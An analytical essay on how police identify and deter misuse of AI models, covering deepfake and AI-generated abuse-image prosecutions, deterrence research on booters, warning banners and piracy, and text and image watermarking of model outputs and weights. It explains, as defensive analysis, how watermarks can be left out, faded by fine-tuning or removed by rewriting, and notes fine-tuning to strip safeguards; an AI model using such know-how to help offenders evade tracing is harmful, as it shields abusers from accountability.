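James Strahler of Ohio was found because he harassed people. One victim had reported 31 calls and texts to her and her mother in nine days, according to Cole (2026) in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says he sent threats and sexual images, some real and some AI-generated, to at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He also put the faces of boys from his community into abuse videos. His phone held more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models, but police learned this only after seizing it.

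In September 2026 Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images, including AI forgeries, without consent. He received 15 years, but the sentence also covered cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child abuse, so it is weak evidence of the usual penalty for a deepfake. Cole reports that local police charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025, and that he kept harassing his victims after his release. Police brought more charges in April, and the FBI arrested him in June after other women came forward. He had posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child abuse material, so a count of images can far exceed the number of offenders.

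In Operation Cumberland, police traced users through a website and its payments. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who ran a platform for AI-generated child abuse material that he had made himself. Users paid a "symbolic" sum for a password. Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated arrests in many countries in February 2025 and announced 273 identified suspects, 25 arrests and 33 house searches, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports 272 suspects in addition to those arrested, and that Europol expected more arrests. Neither report gives the total number of users, so the share that police identified can't be calculated from them.

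The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* describes how police found one suspect in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, who had used the Danish operator's platform and paid for a subscription through PayPal. Investigators needed production orders, which are legal demands for a company's customer data, to identify him from those records. The payment was small, but PayPal had a record of who made it. The operator made the images, so a customer could have become a suspect without ever using an AI model.

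In other cases, police came across AI images while investigating something else:

- In Utah, a woman reported that Jared Marsh had explicit photographs of her without her consent. Police searched his phone and found about 20 pictures of children aged 12 to 17 that someone had altered to make them look naked, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).
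- In Alaska, Anthaney O'Connor contacted the police himself to report another man's sexual interest in children. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography* says that O'Connor had also made AI-generated abuse images.
- In Britain, officers arrested Charles Cornelius at Manchester Airport over indecent images of children. They found AI-generated images and the prompts for them when they examined his devices, according to the National Crime Agency's *Man who stockpiled over 43,000 indecent images of children sentenced*.

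Offenders in these cases drew attention by contacting a victim, sharing images, paying for access or coming under suspicion for another crime. The model itself did not lead police to any of them.

But these are all cases that the police solved. People who generate images at home and never share them, pay for them or contact a victim would not appear in such a list, however many there are. The cases therefore show which behaviour exposes offenders, but not how many remain hidden. Fraudsters, by contrast, have to contact victims and receive money, which leaves traces. The low charge rate for fraud shows that these traces often aren't enough to bring charges, especially when the offender is abroad.

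### Grok and the limits of a provider's records

The investigations into Grok suggest that provider records are not enough to identify offenders, even when the model is closed. In January 2026 reports emerged that people were using Grok to undress photographs of real women and post the results on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that British police have since failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases. Victims said that X had not answered requests for information, and some of the users were anonymous or overseas. Creating such an image without consent had become a crime in England and Wales earlier in the year, but IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, missing platform data and national borders still hindered investigations.

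The FBI had more success with the same service. Court Watch reports that agents obtained a warrant for the Grok conversations of Simon Tuck, an American accused of harassing a couple he knew. X handed over prompts that had produced about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. Tuck also allegedly falsely reported the husband to his employer and sent armed police to the couple's home with a hoax emergency call.

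The FBI had two advantages over the British police. It could serve an American warrant on an American company, and it already had a suspect, so the prompts added to the evidence against that person. The British police often started with an image from an unknown account and needed X to identify the user. A provider's records help only if the provider releases them and they point to a real person. If a foreign provider does not cooperate, police may be little better off than if the offender had used an open-weight model.

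### The ruling on private possession

Anderegg's case has also changed what American prosecutors can do about images kept at home. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of the charge that he had possessed obscene AI-generated images of children. Prosecutors accepted that the images depicted no real child.

The opinion, reproduced in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), rests on three US Supreme Court decisions. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that the government cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban private possession of child abuse images because they record the abuse of a real child and demand for them encourages more abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it refused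 to apply that reasoning to images made without real children. The Seventh Circuit concluded that *Stanley* protected Anderegg's private possession and that the *Osborne* exception did not apply.

The government argued that such images could help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal and sustain the market for real abuse images. It also argued that AI images now look so real that prosecutors will struggle to prove that a genuine photograph shows an actual child, and that police will waste time searching for children who do not exist. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that only that court could reconsider them.

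Two of the three judges added that they would welcome such guidance. They pointed out that a major dataset used to train image generators had contained hundreds of real abuse images, so demand for AI-generated material might increase demand for real material. The child-protection group PACT makes a similar point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* and wants the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision.

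The ruling does not legalize all AI-generated abuse images. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending obscene material to a minor. People can still go to prison for possessing abuse images of real children, even at home. The 2002 decision also left in place a separate ban on altering innocent pictures of real children to make them sexual. Three weeks after the Anderegg ruling, Marsh received five years for possessing such pictures, though in Utah, which is outside the Seventh Circuit. The appeal did not settle whether the government may punish someone for producing wholly artificial images at home for private use, the question that matters most for people who run open-weight models alone.

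The ruling would not have stopped police from finding Anderegg, because Meta's report concerned images he had allegedly sent to someone else. The ruling matters more for people who have shared nothing. In those three states, a tip that someone keeps wholly artificial images at home may no longer be enough for a search warrant, because prosecutors cannot charge that possession alone. If police find such images while searching a device for another reason, prosecutors will need evidence that the owner made or distributed them, or that a real child appears in them. Saved prompts could help prove that the owner made them, but the case would then depend on the production charge, which the appeals court has not yet ruled on.

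## Does enforcement deter people who feel anonymous online?

People who misuse a model at home may face little risk of punishment, but the law could still deter them if they believed the risk was higher. No published study appears to have tested whether the threat of punishment changes how people use open-weight models. The closest evidence comes from deepfake forums, cyberattacks for hire, hacked computers and music piracy. People in these settings also felt safe from the law, and researchers could measure their activity before and after lawmakers, courts or police acted.

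### Deepfake forums after the Take It Down Act

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. The president had already indicated he would sign it, so anyone following the news could expect publishing a sexual deepfake to become a federal crime within weeks. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the anonymous message board 4chan, and they left the other two unnamed to avoid sending visitors there.

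The researchers used synthetic control to estimate how active the deepfake section of each site would have been without the vote. They took sections of the same site devoted to other kinds of pornography and weighted them so that their combined activity matched that of the deepfake section before the vote. Afterward, activity in the main section they studied on each site rose above this benchmark, whereas deterrence should have pushed it below. The first unnamed site averaged 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. The second had 103 more posts tagged as AI-generated, though posts tagged "fakes" or "celebrities" did not change significantly. A 4chan board for requests had about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86 percent opened with a request for a sexual fake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

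These increases do not prove that the law had no effect. Some MrDeepfakes users probably moved to the other sites, an example of displacement, in which offenders move to another tool, site or method after one is closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of the vote. On the first site the rise began in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan had only just recovered from an 11-day outage. AI tools were also improving, which would have increased the number of fakes but not the ordinary pornography in the benchmark. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect.

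The law was also new, and people on these forums were responding to news of it without having seen anyone punished under it. Strahler's sentence, the first under the Act, came a year after the counts end, and the researchers saw no sign that the three sites were removing material.

### Sentences, takedowns and adverts

Researchers know more about how visible enforcement affects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Operating or using a booter is illegal in most countries, but the operators researchers interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police.

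In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, using records from decoy computers that offenders had unknowingly used. They modelled the long-term trend and seasonal pattern, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. They found five, each after a prominent event.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
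|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

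The largest fall in attacks followed a court case, but Collier and colleagues conclude that sentencing had no consistent effect. Other events were disrupting the market around the time of the Mirai case, and attacks fell by 37 percent in Russia after the vDOS sentencing but did not change significantly in the United States. Harsher sentences were not consistently followed by larger falls. The Mirai offender received six months' home confinement, community service and an order to pay $8.6 million. A British court sentenced the 19-year-old operator of another booter to 24 months in April 2017, and no significant fall followed. The researchers found the falls first and chose from more than a dozen events when matching them, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

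Takedowns can reduce attacks without deterring anyone, because customers may be unable to find a working service. They can also provoke retaliation. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks, apparently in reprisal against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

A British advertising campaign is a better test of deterrence, because it left the booters running. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, warning them that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on the UK grew throughout 2017, with a trend-line slope of 3.2. During the campaign the slope was −0.1, while the slope for attacks on the US rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed after August. The comparison assumes that offenders mostly attack people in their own country,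 which is plausible for gamers, and it rests on a single campaign.

Collier and colleagues doubt that this was classical deterrence, in which people weigh the risk of punishment. Many booter users believed their activity was harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted that belief. Because the number of attacks stopped growing but did not fall, the researchers think the campaign mainly kept new people from starting. If so, a similar advert might influence a teenager who does not know that making a sexual deepfake of a classmate can be a crime. It would probably have less effect on someone who already knows the images are illegal and has taken precautions.

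Police later combined takedowns with messages on a larger scale. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a campaign that began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second round of seizures in May 2023 covered 13 more addresses. The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, posted on HackForums and again bought search adverts.

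The first round of seizures against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, cut attacks by 20 to 40 percent for at most about six weeks, and part of that drop may have been an ordinary Christmas dip. The second round had little effect. Of the 48 web addresses seized in the first round, more than half were replaced, typically within a day, but 23 never returned. All the booters seized in the second round came back, after a median of two days. The replacement sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits, yet attack numbers recovered, perhaps because customers found new services or other methods.

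Perceptions of risk did change. Five years earlier, HackForums users had mostly dismissed the British police as incapable, but now some wrote that they feared arrest, and few still claimed that booters were legal. Vu and colleagues caution that these posts were few and that the forum no longer seems to be a major source of booter customers, so the people who became more afraid may not have been the ones launching the attacks.

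Booter customers also took few precautions. Only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites came through a known proxy, a service that hides a visitor's network address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Police who obtained a booter's records could identify many of its users, and in 2016 they arrested or cautioned some. The booter studies therefore show how offenders respond when police can find many of them but choose to pursue few. That is an easier problem than deterring misuse of open-weight models, where police can identify few offenders.

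### A treaty that made cooperation easier

Police can find more offenders when other countries help them. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires members to outlaw hacking and related offences and to cooperate in investigations. Hui, Kim and Wang compared DDoS attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. In countries that enforced the treaty, attacks fell by at least 11.8 percent. They found no similar effect where a country had opted out of provisions on international cooperation. This suggests that offenders responded to the prospect of a cross-border investigation, and that criminalising the attacks was not enough on its own.

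The treaty displaced some cybercrime to countries that had not signed it, according to a university summary of the study (HKUST, 2017). Offenders could choose a victim in another country just as easily, so the worldwide reduction must have been smaller than the reduction among members. The study also covers only one kind of attack, which victims notice immediately.

### Warnings during the act

An organisation can warn people while they are breaking the law rather than in advance. Maimon and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* by setting up computers solely to be hacked. Some displayed a warning once an offender had broken in, and the others displayed nothing. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins. The second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

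The warning shortened offenders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or break in less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which people continue to offend but limit how much they do to reduce their risk. Maimon and colleagues also found that, on repeat visits, the warning had less effect when the computer had a fast connection, which makes it more useful to an offender. The larger reward seems to have outweighed some of the added risk, as Becker's rule predicts.

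In a follow-up study, *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) showed some offenders a message saying that the computer was under surveillance. During longer first visits, those who saw the message were less likely to type any commands. The researchers call this "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. In both studies the message appeared on somebody else's computer, so the offender had reason to believe its owner was watching. A warning on the offender's own machine would be much less convincing.

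In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access 'Barely Legal' Pornography* (2022), the Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues built a decoy pornography website and randomly assigned several hundred visitors either to go straight to it or to see a warning first. A second trial used a site that invited men to upload sexual images of women. In both trials, visitors who saw a warning were less likely to continue, though many still did.

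These trials are closer to intimate-image abuse than the hacking studies are, and because people were randomly assigned to see a warning or not, the warnings probably caused the difference. But the researchers could not follow people who turned back, and some may have gone to another site. The decoys also offered nothing plainly illegal, for ethical and legal reasons, so they probably attracted curious people more than committed offenders.

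### A few lawsuits among millions of file sharers

Very many people have broken the law by pirating music, and only a few have faced any consequence. In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individuals who shared songs online. By the time it abandoned the policy in 2008, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people, out of tens of millions who shared files.

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues followed more than 2,000 file sharers for *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006). Most heavy sharers cut back, and lighter sharers cut back less. The industry had announced that it would sue the heaviest sharers, so those with the most reason to worry responded most strongly. But the lawsuits did not end piracy, and plenty of music remained available.

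France tried warnings on a larger scale. Under its 2009 HADOPI law, internet subscribers whose connections had been used for piracy could receive two warnings, followed by a fine or a temporary loss of internet access. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries, and estimated that growing awareness of the law raised song sales by 22.5 percent and album sales by 25 percent. Sales rose most in heavily pirated genres, such as rap, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

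Much of the increase in sales came before the agency sent its first warning in October 2010, so people seem to have been responding to publicity about the risk. But sales are only an indirect measure of piracy. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014), a survey of French internet users, found no deterrent effect on piracy itself. Some of those who understood the law best had switched to methods the agency did not monitor.

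On the file-sharing networks that both campaigns targeted, users could see one another's network addresses. An investigator could join, record an address and ask the internet provider who the subscriber was. The chance of a lawsuit was low because there were so many offenders, and the record companies could have sued many more people if they had been willing to pay.

### Concentrating on a few people at a time

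When the police can identify offenders but lack the staff to pursue them all, the order in which they act can affect deterrence. In *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), the policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer explained that this is because each person's risk of punishment depends on how many others offend, since the same few officers have to deal with them all.

Suppose a group has ten members. Each can gain $100 a month from an offence, and punishment feels like a loss of $160. The police can punish two people a month and choose at random if more than two offend.

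| Members who offend | Chance of punishment for each | Expected cost | Worth it for $100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | $160 | No |
| 3 | 67% | $107 | No |
| 4 | 50% | $80 | Yes |
| 10 | 20% | $32 | Yes |

With the same two officers' worth of work, the same group of ten people can commit ten offences a month or none. If all ten offend, each gains by continuing, and the police punish two people every month without reducing crime. But none of them would gain by starting if nobody else was offending.

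A temporary increase in enforcement could get the whole group to stop offending. If the police could handle seven cases instead of two for a month, each member would face an expected cost of $112 and would do better to stop. The police could then go back to handling two cases, because with no one else offending, any single offender would again be certain to face enforcement.

The police can also deter all ten members of a group without extra staff. They number the members from one to ten, tell everyone the order, and promise to punish the two lowest-numbered people who offend. Members one and two would certainly be punished if they offended, so they stop. The police are then free to punish members three and four, who stop as well, and so on down the list. In theory, all ten stop and the police never have to punish anyone.

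In practice, some people will not respond to a threat of enforcement. In *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) calculated how much this matters for a government that can take only a few tax debtors to court. Suppose the government works down a list of 1,000 debtors, can pursue 20 of them, and one in ten cannot pay whatever the threat. The first 200 people will include about 20 who do not pay, and pursuing them uses all the government's capacity. The other 180 pay, but the 800 further down the list face no threat. If four in ten could not pay, the threat would reach only the first 50 people, and about 30 would pay. More generally, if the government can pursue a share α of the debtors and a share q cannot respond, the threat reaches a share α / q of the list.

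In laboratory experiments by Chassang and colleagues, ranking people raised payments above what random enforcement achieved, but only when players received updates on their position as those ahead of them paid. A later paper, also called *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, describes a field trial with 13,432 property taxpayers in a district of Lima, Peru. In its model, ranking the taxpayers and sending threats in small batches raises about 10 percent more revenue from the same number of collection actions. The gain is useful but modest, and the district already knew who owed the money.

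### When the members have no names

Concentrating enforcement can make up for a shortage of officers, but not for a lack of evidence. The example assumed that the police could punish anyone they chose to pursue. Suppose instead that they can trace an offence to a given member only one time in ten. Even the member at the top of the list then faces an expected cost of $16, so that person continues to offend and the chain never starts. With these numbers, the police must trace more than 62.5 percent of offences (100 / 160) before the first member stops.

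The police could try ranking usernames on a forum. A username gives them somewhere to send the threat, but its owner will take the threat seriously only if the police seem able to identify them. The owner can also abandon the account and open another that isn't on the list. People who ignore the message or doubt that it applies to them would weaken the scheme further, much like the debtors who could not pay.

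Police don't need names in advance if they rank offences instead of people. Chassang and colleagues cite Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang killings in several American cities, in which police prioritised homicides in the order they occurred. No gang wanted to commit the first one, though the programme's success varied. A police force could similarly announce that it will assign all its digital investigators to the next deepfake of a local schoolchild. That might work in a school, where somebody will probably report the image and there are few possible suspects. It would not deter someone who makes images alone and shows them to no one.

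### Where a warning could reach a model's user

The NCA's adverts, the warning banners and Prichard's decoy sites all relied on systems that someone other than the offender controlled. A person running an open-weight model offline uses no such system. A developer could add a warning to the software around the model, but the user could remove it as easily as a filter. Any message therefore has to reach people before they download the model, or when they later go online to get help or share what they have made.

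Search engines are the most promising place for warnings, because someone looking for a nudify app or a model without safeguards may not have offended yet, and the British adverts seem to have worked best on newcomers. Companies that host models could also show warnings on the download pages of models that people often misuse. Either way, a user might see the warning once and then run the model for years. Even the banners in hacked computers, which appeared at every break-in, mostly just shortened the visits.

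Warnings must also be true. Since the Anderegg ruling, a warning that possessing any AI-generated abuse image is a crime would be false in three American states, though a warning that sharing such images is a crime would still be accurate.

Police warnings on forums could lead more offenders to run open-weight models at home, where they are harder to find, if the warnings convince them that online services are dangerous but do not convince them to stop. Members of dark-web abuse forums already warn one another off cloud-based models, and some of the best-informed French file sharers moved to methods that nobody was monitoring.

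## Can watermarks and forensic tools identify the user?

Nobody can monitor a model that runs offline, but its output often leaves the computer that produced it. If the output carried a reliable sign of its origin, police could work backwards from a fraudulent message or an abusive image. The main tool for this is the watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's output or weights that a detector can test for.

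Attribution can mean tracing an output to a model, to a particular copy of that model, or to the person who ran it. Police need to identify the person, but current tools work best at identifying the model.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A watermark alters that pick. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023:

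1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list makes up a fixed share, γ, of the vocabulary.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and then picks the next token as usual.
4. It draws up new lists for the token after that, and so on to the end of the text.

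Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely as the next word, and only "overcast" is green. A bonus of 2 raises the probability of "overcast" from 50 to 88 percent. A reader would not notice, because either word fits and the lists keep changing. When only one word makes sense, the bonus has almost no effect.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has N tokens and S of them are green, the z-score shows how far the count lies above what chance would produce, measured in standard deviations:

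z = (S − γN) / √(N × γ × (1 − γ))

With γ at one half, an unmarked text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 135, z is 35 / 7.07, or 4.95. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in a million texts. Short messages are hard to test because, with only 40 tokens and the same proportion of green ones (27), z falls to 2.2, which unmarked text would reach once or twice in a hundred.

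The formula for the false alarm rate is also an approximation. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that its watermark test consistently had a higher false alarm rate than the theoretical one. The test wrongly flagged 12 to 56 of 500 texts, depending on the threshold.

Some providers of closed models now watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The method uses a key to make the random choice between plausible words, so it does not need to favour any word overall. The watermark is weaker in short passages, factual statements and computer code, and a complete rewrite removes it. It contains no information about the user, so police who find watermarked text would learn which company to approach but would still need its account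 records to identify the user.

Anyone checking for a watermark would need help from whoever holds the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark from outside. A published test found nothing in any of its ten initial configurations on a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the model had refused many of the requests, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unwatermarked model also produced a pattern of about the same size.

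### Marks trained into the weights

This kind of watermark depends on the software that picks the tokens, which is separate from the weights. The provider of a closed model runs that software itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses their own software and can leave out the watermarking step, as Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenMarkX*. A user might leave it out without knowing it exists.

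The same problem affects images when the watermark is added after the model generates them. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this approach offers open releases little or no security. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build the watermark into the model's weights, so that ordinary software produces marked output.

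For text, a developer can train a "student" model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model that uses the normal watermarking step. The student picks up the teacher's preference for certain words, but imperfectly. In one test by Xue and colleagues, a standard detection score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, fell from 0.99 for the teacher to 0.84 for the student. A stronger watermark is easier to learn but makes the writing worse. Xue and colleagues' own method, OpenMark, trains the detector's rule together with the model, so that the rule adapts to patterns the model can learn. *OpenStamp* (2026) instead builds the watermark into the model's final layer.

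Many image generators first create a compressed version of a picture, which a component called the decoder expands into pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes Stable Signature, a method in which the developer fine-tunes the decoder until a second program can read a chosen string of bits hidden in every image the decoder produces. Rebuffi and colleagues developed a related method, DistSeal, which can train either the decoder or the generator that comes before it to embed a 64-bit message.

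The table shows how well OpenMark and DistSeal survived ordinary changes. The text column gives the share of marked texts that the detector found when set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts. The image columns give the share of bits read correctly, which would be 50 percent by guessing.

| Change | Text | Image, mark in decoder | Image, mark in generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
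| Compressing the image file | Does not apply | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Compressing, cropping and darkening the image | Does not apply | 91.3% | 83.4% |
| Storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory | 77–91% | No figure | No figure |
| Fine-tuning the model | 43% after 300 steps, 17% after 1,500 | Unaffected if only the generator changes | 70–82% after 2,500 steps |

The marks survive compression well, but fine-tuning weakens both the text mark and the one in the image generator. The text mark faded when the model was trained on maths problems, even though nobody was trying to remove it. The image mark weakened after fine-tuning on just 50 pictures. People also fine-tune models to disable safeguards, so some of the models most useful to offenders would probably lose a trained-in watermark as a side effect. The decoder mark can be lost in other ways, and Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge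 that someone determined to remove any watermark may succeed.

A degraded watermark may still be evidence. If a detector reads 70 percent of a 64-bit message correctly, it has matched about 45 bits, and an unmarked image would match at least that many by chance about once in a thousand times. Such a match might help an investigator who already suspects a particular model, but it would be weak evidence in a search through millions of images.

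Investigators can also look for traces that the developer did not add deliberately. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes research on model fingerprinting, which identifies a model by statistical quirks in its output. Much of the early work used an older type of image generator. Fingerprinting also leads to a model and not to its user.

Identifying a model by its watermark can work well if the watermark is intact. Xue and colleagues put separate watermarks in three language models and tested each detector on the output of all three. Each detector flagged 91 to 92 percent of its own model's texts and at most 1.3 percent of the others'. But even a perfect result would not let police identify the user of a model that anyone can download, because millions of people may have a copy.

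Watermarks and forensic tools are more useful if the offender used a website or app that runs an open-weight model for its customers. If the operator adds its own watermark, the police can identify the service and ask for its customer records.

### Giving every user a different copy

A developer could narrow the search by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the model. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, propose a way to do this without retraining the model for each copy. Their method, PPMoE, works on language models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts.

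Each licensee gets an eight-digit code, such as 31020501, in which each digit has six possible values. The developer trains a small add-on for every combination of position and digit, 48 in all, and merges the eight that match a licensee's code into that licensee's copy. In principle, the 48 add-ons could produce about 1.7 million different copies (6⁸), although a code designed to withstand tampering would allow fewer.

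The developer reads the code by giving the model a secret trigger phrase for each position and observing which experts it uses. This method identified the right licensee in up to 100 percent of tests when the researchers could inspect the weights, and in at least 98.8 percent when they could see only the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens.

The add-ons stay inactive unless the model receives a trigger. A fraudulent message written with a marked copy would therefore contain no trace of the licensee's code, and an investigator would need access to the suspect's model. PPMoE is designed to identify who leaked a model or used it in breach of a licence. A distinct mark in each copy might have identified the source of two leaks that Liu and colleagues mention. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on a file-sharing network within days.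 The French developer Mistral blamed the other leak on an employee of an early customer.

A watermark unique to each recipient can point to the person who leaked a model, but it cannot identify the people who use the leaked copies, because those copies all carry the same mark. An ordinary public release has this problem from the start. The host offers everyone the same file, so the output cannot show which copy produced it.

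A host could mark each downloaded copy differently, but it would need some form of registration to know who received each one. Users could still pass their copies on, or several could combine theirs to obscure the mark, which researchers call collusion. PPMoE uses codes designed to resist collusion by up to a chosen number of users, and *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for image generators. Limiting the number of colluders is easier among a few hundred companies with contracts than among anonymous members of the public, where one person might register many times.

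### How much text does it take to name one user?

Even if a developer overcame these problems and gave every user a different key that marked all text generated by that user's copy, identifying one user would take more text than detecting that text came from a model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how much more text is needed in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*.

Detection answers a yes-or-no question, so the amount of text it needs does not depend on the number of users. Naming one of N users requires enough information to rule out all the others, and each token supplies only a limited amount. For watermarks that leave the overall probabilities of the model's output unchanged, the minimum number of tokens, n, is approximately

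n = log N / h

where log is the natural logarithm and h measures how unpredictable each token is on average. If h is 0.5, naming one of 1,000 users takes about 14 tokens, one of a million takes 28, and one of a billion takes 41. A thousandfold increase in the number of users adds only about 14 tokens.

These figures apply to ideal conditions, in which the detector knows every user's key and the model's normal probabilities, and nobody has edited the text. Li and colleagues say the equivalent result for edited text remains an open problem.

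A watermark that slightly favours certain words needs more text. The amount needed to identify one of N users grows roughly in proportion to log N / Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the watermark may distort each choice. If Δ is 0.01, identifying one of a million users takes on the order of 1,400 tokens, while detection takes on the order of 100. For texts between those lengths, the detector can show that the model wrote the text, but no method can reliably identify whose copy did. Many scam messages would be too short to identify the user.

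### One million copies and ten innocent matches

A detector that compares a text with many keys has many chances to match the wrong one. Suppose a register contains one million copies, and the probability that an innocent person's copy matches a given text by chance is one in 100,000. The expected number of innocent matches is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the offender's copy also matches, the police have eleven suspects, ten of them innocent. Everyone who matches is innocent if the offender never registered. Narrowing a million possible suspects to eleven could help police who have other evidence, such as a location, but it would hardly justify searching eleven homes.

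To keep the probability of any innocent match at about 1 percent, the false-match rate for each copy must be

0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

or one in 100 million. The identification method that Li and colleagues analyse sets its threshold in this way, dividing the acceptable overall risk by the number of users. The stricter threshold requires little extra text in theory. In the 200-token example, moving from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million raises the required number of green tokens from about 130 to about 140.

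Showing that a real detector meets such a standard is much harder. Researchers would have to test hundreds of millions of unmarked texts to observe an error that rare, or rely on a formula. OpenMark set its detector to a false-positive rate of 1 percent and measured rates between 0.8 and 1.3 percent on unmarked text. That is good enough for research, but checking a text against a million separate keys at a 1 percent rate would produce about 10,000 false matches.

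The 1 percent overall risk of a false match applies to each text, so if police checked 1,000 unrelated messages against the register, they should expect about ten false matches. A court would need to know how many messages and copies the police had searched, as well as how closely the suspect's copy matched.

Even a correct match would identify only a copy of the model, not the person who used it. Several people may share a computer, an employee may use a company's licence, or someone may have stolen the model file. An offender might also try to forge another user's mark. A match could still give police a reason to look for other evidence, such as prompts saved on a device.

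### What the labelling laws require

Developers have a commercial reason not to watermark, since customers may prefer a product that leaves no mark. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly because people might use it less. The European Union, California and China have since brought labelling rules into force, mainly to help people recognise AI-generated content rather than to identify who made it.

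| Law | Main duties | Start date | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI systems mark their output; users who publish deepfakes disclose them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market | Covered, with no general exemption for free and open-source systems |
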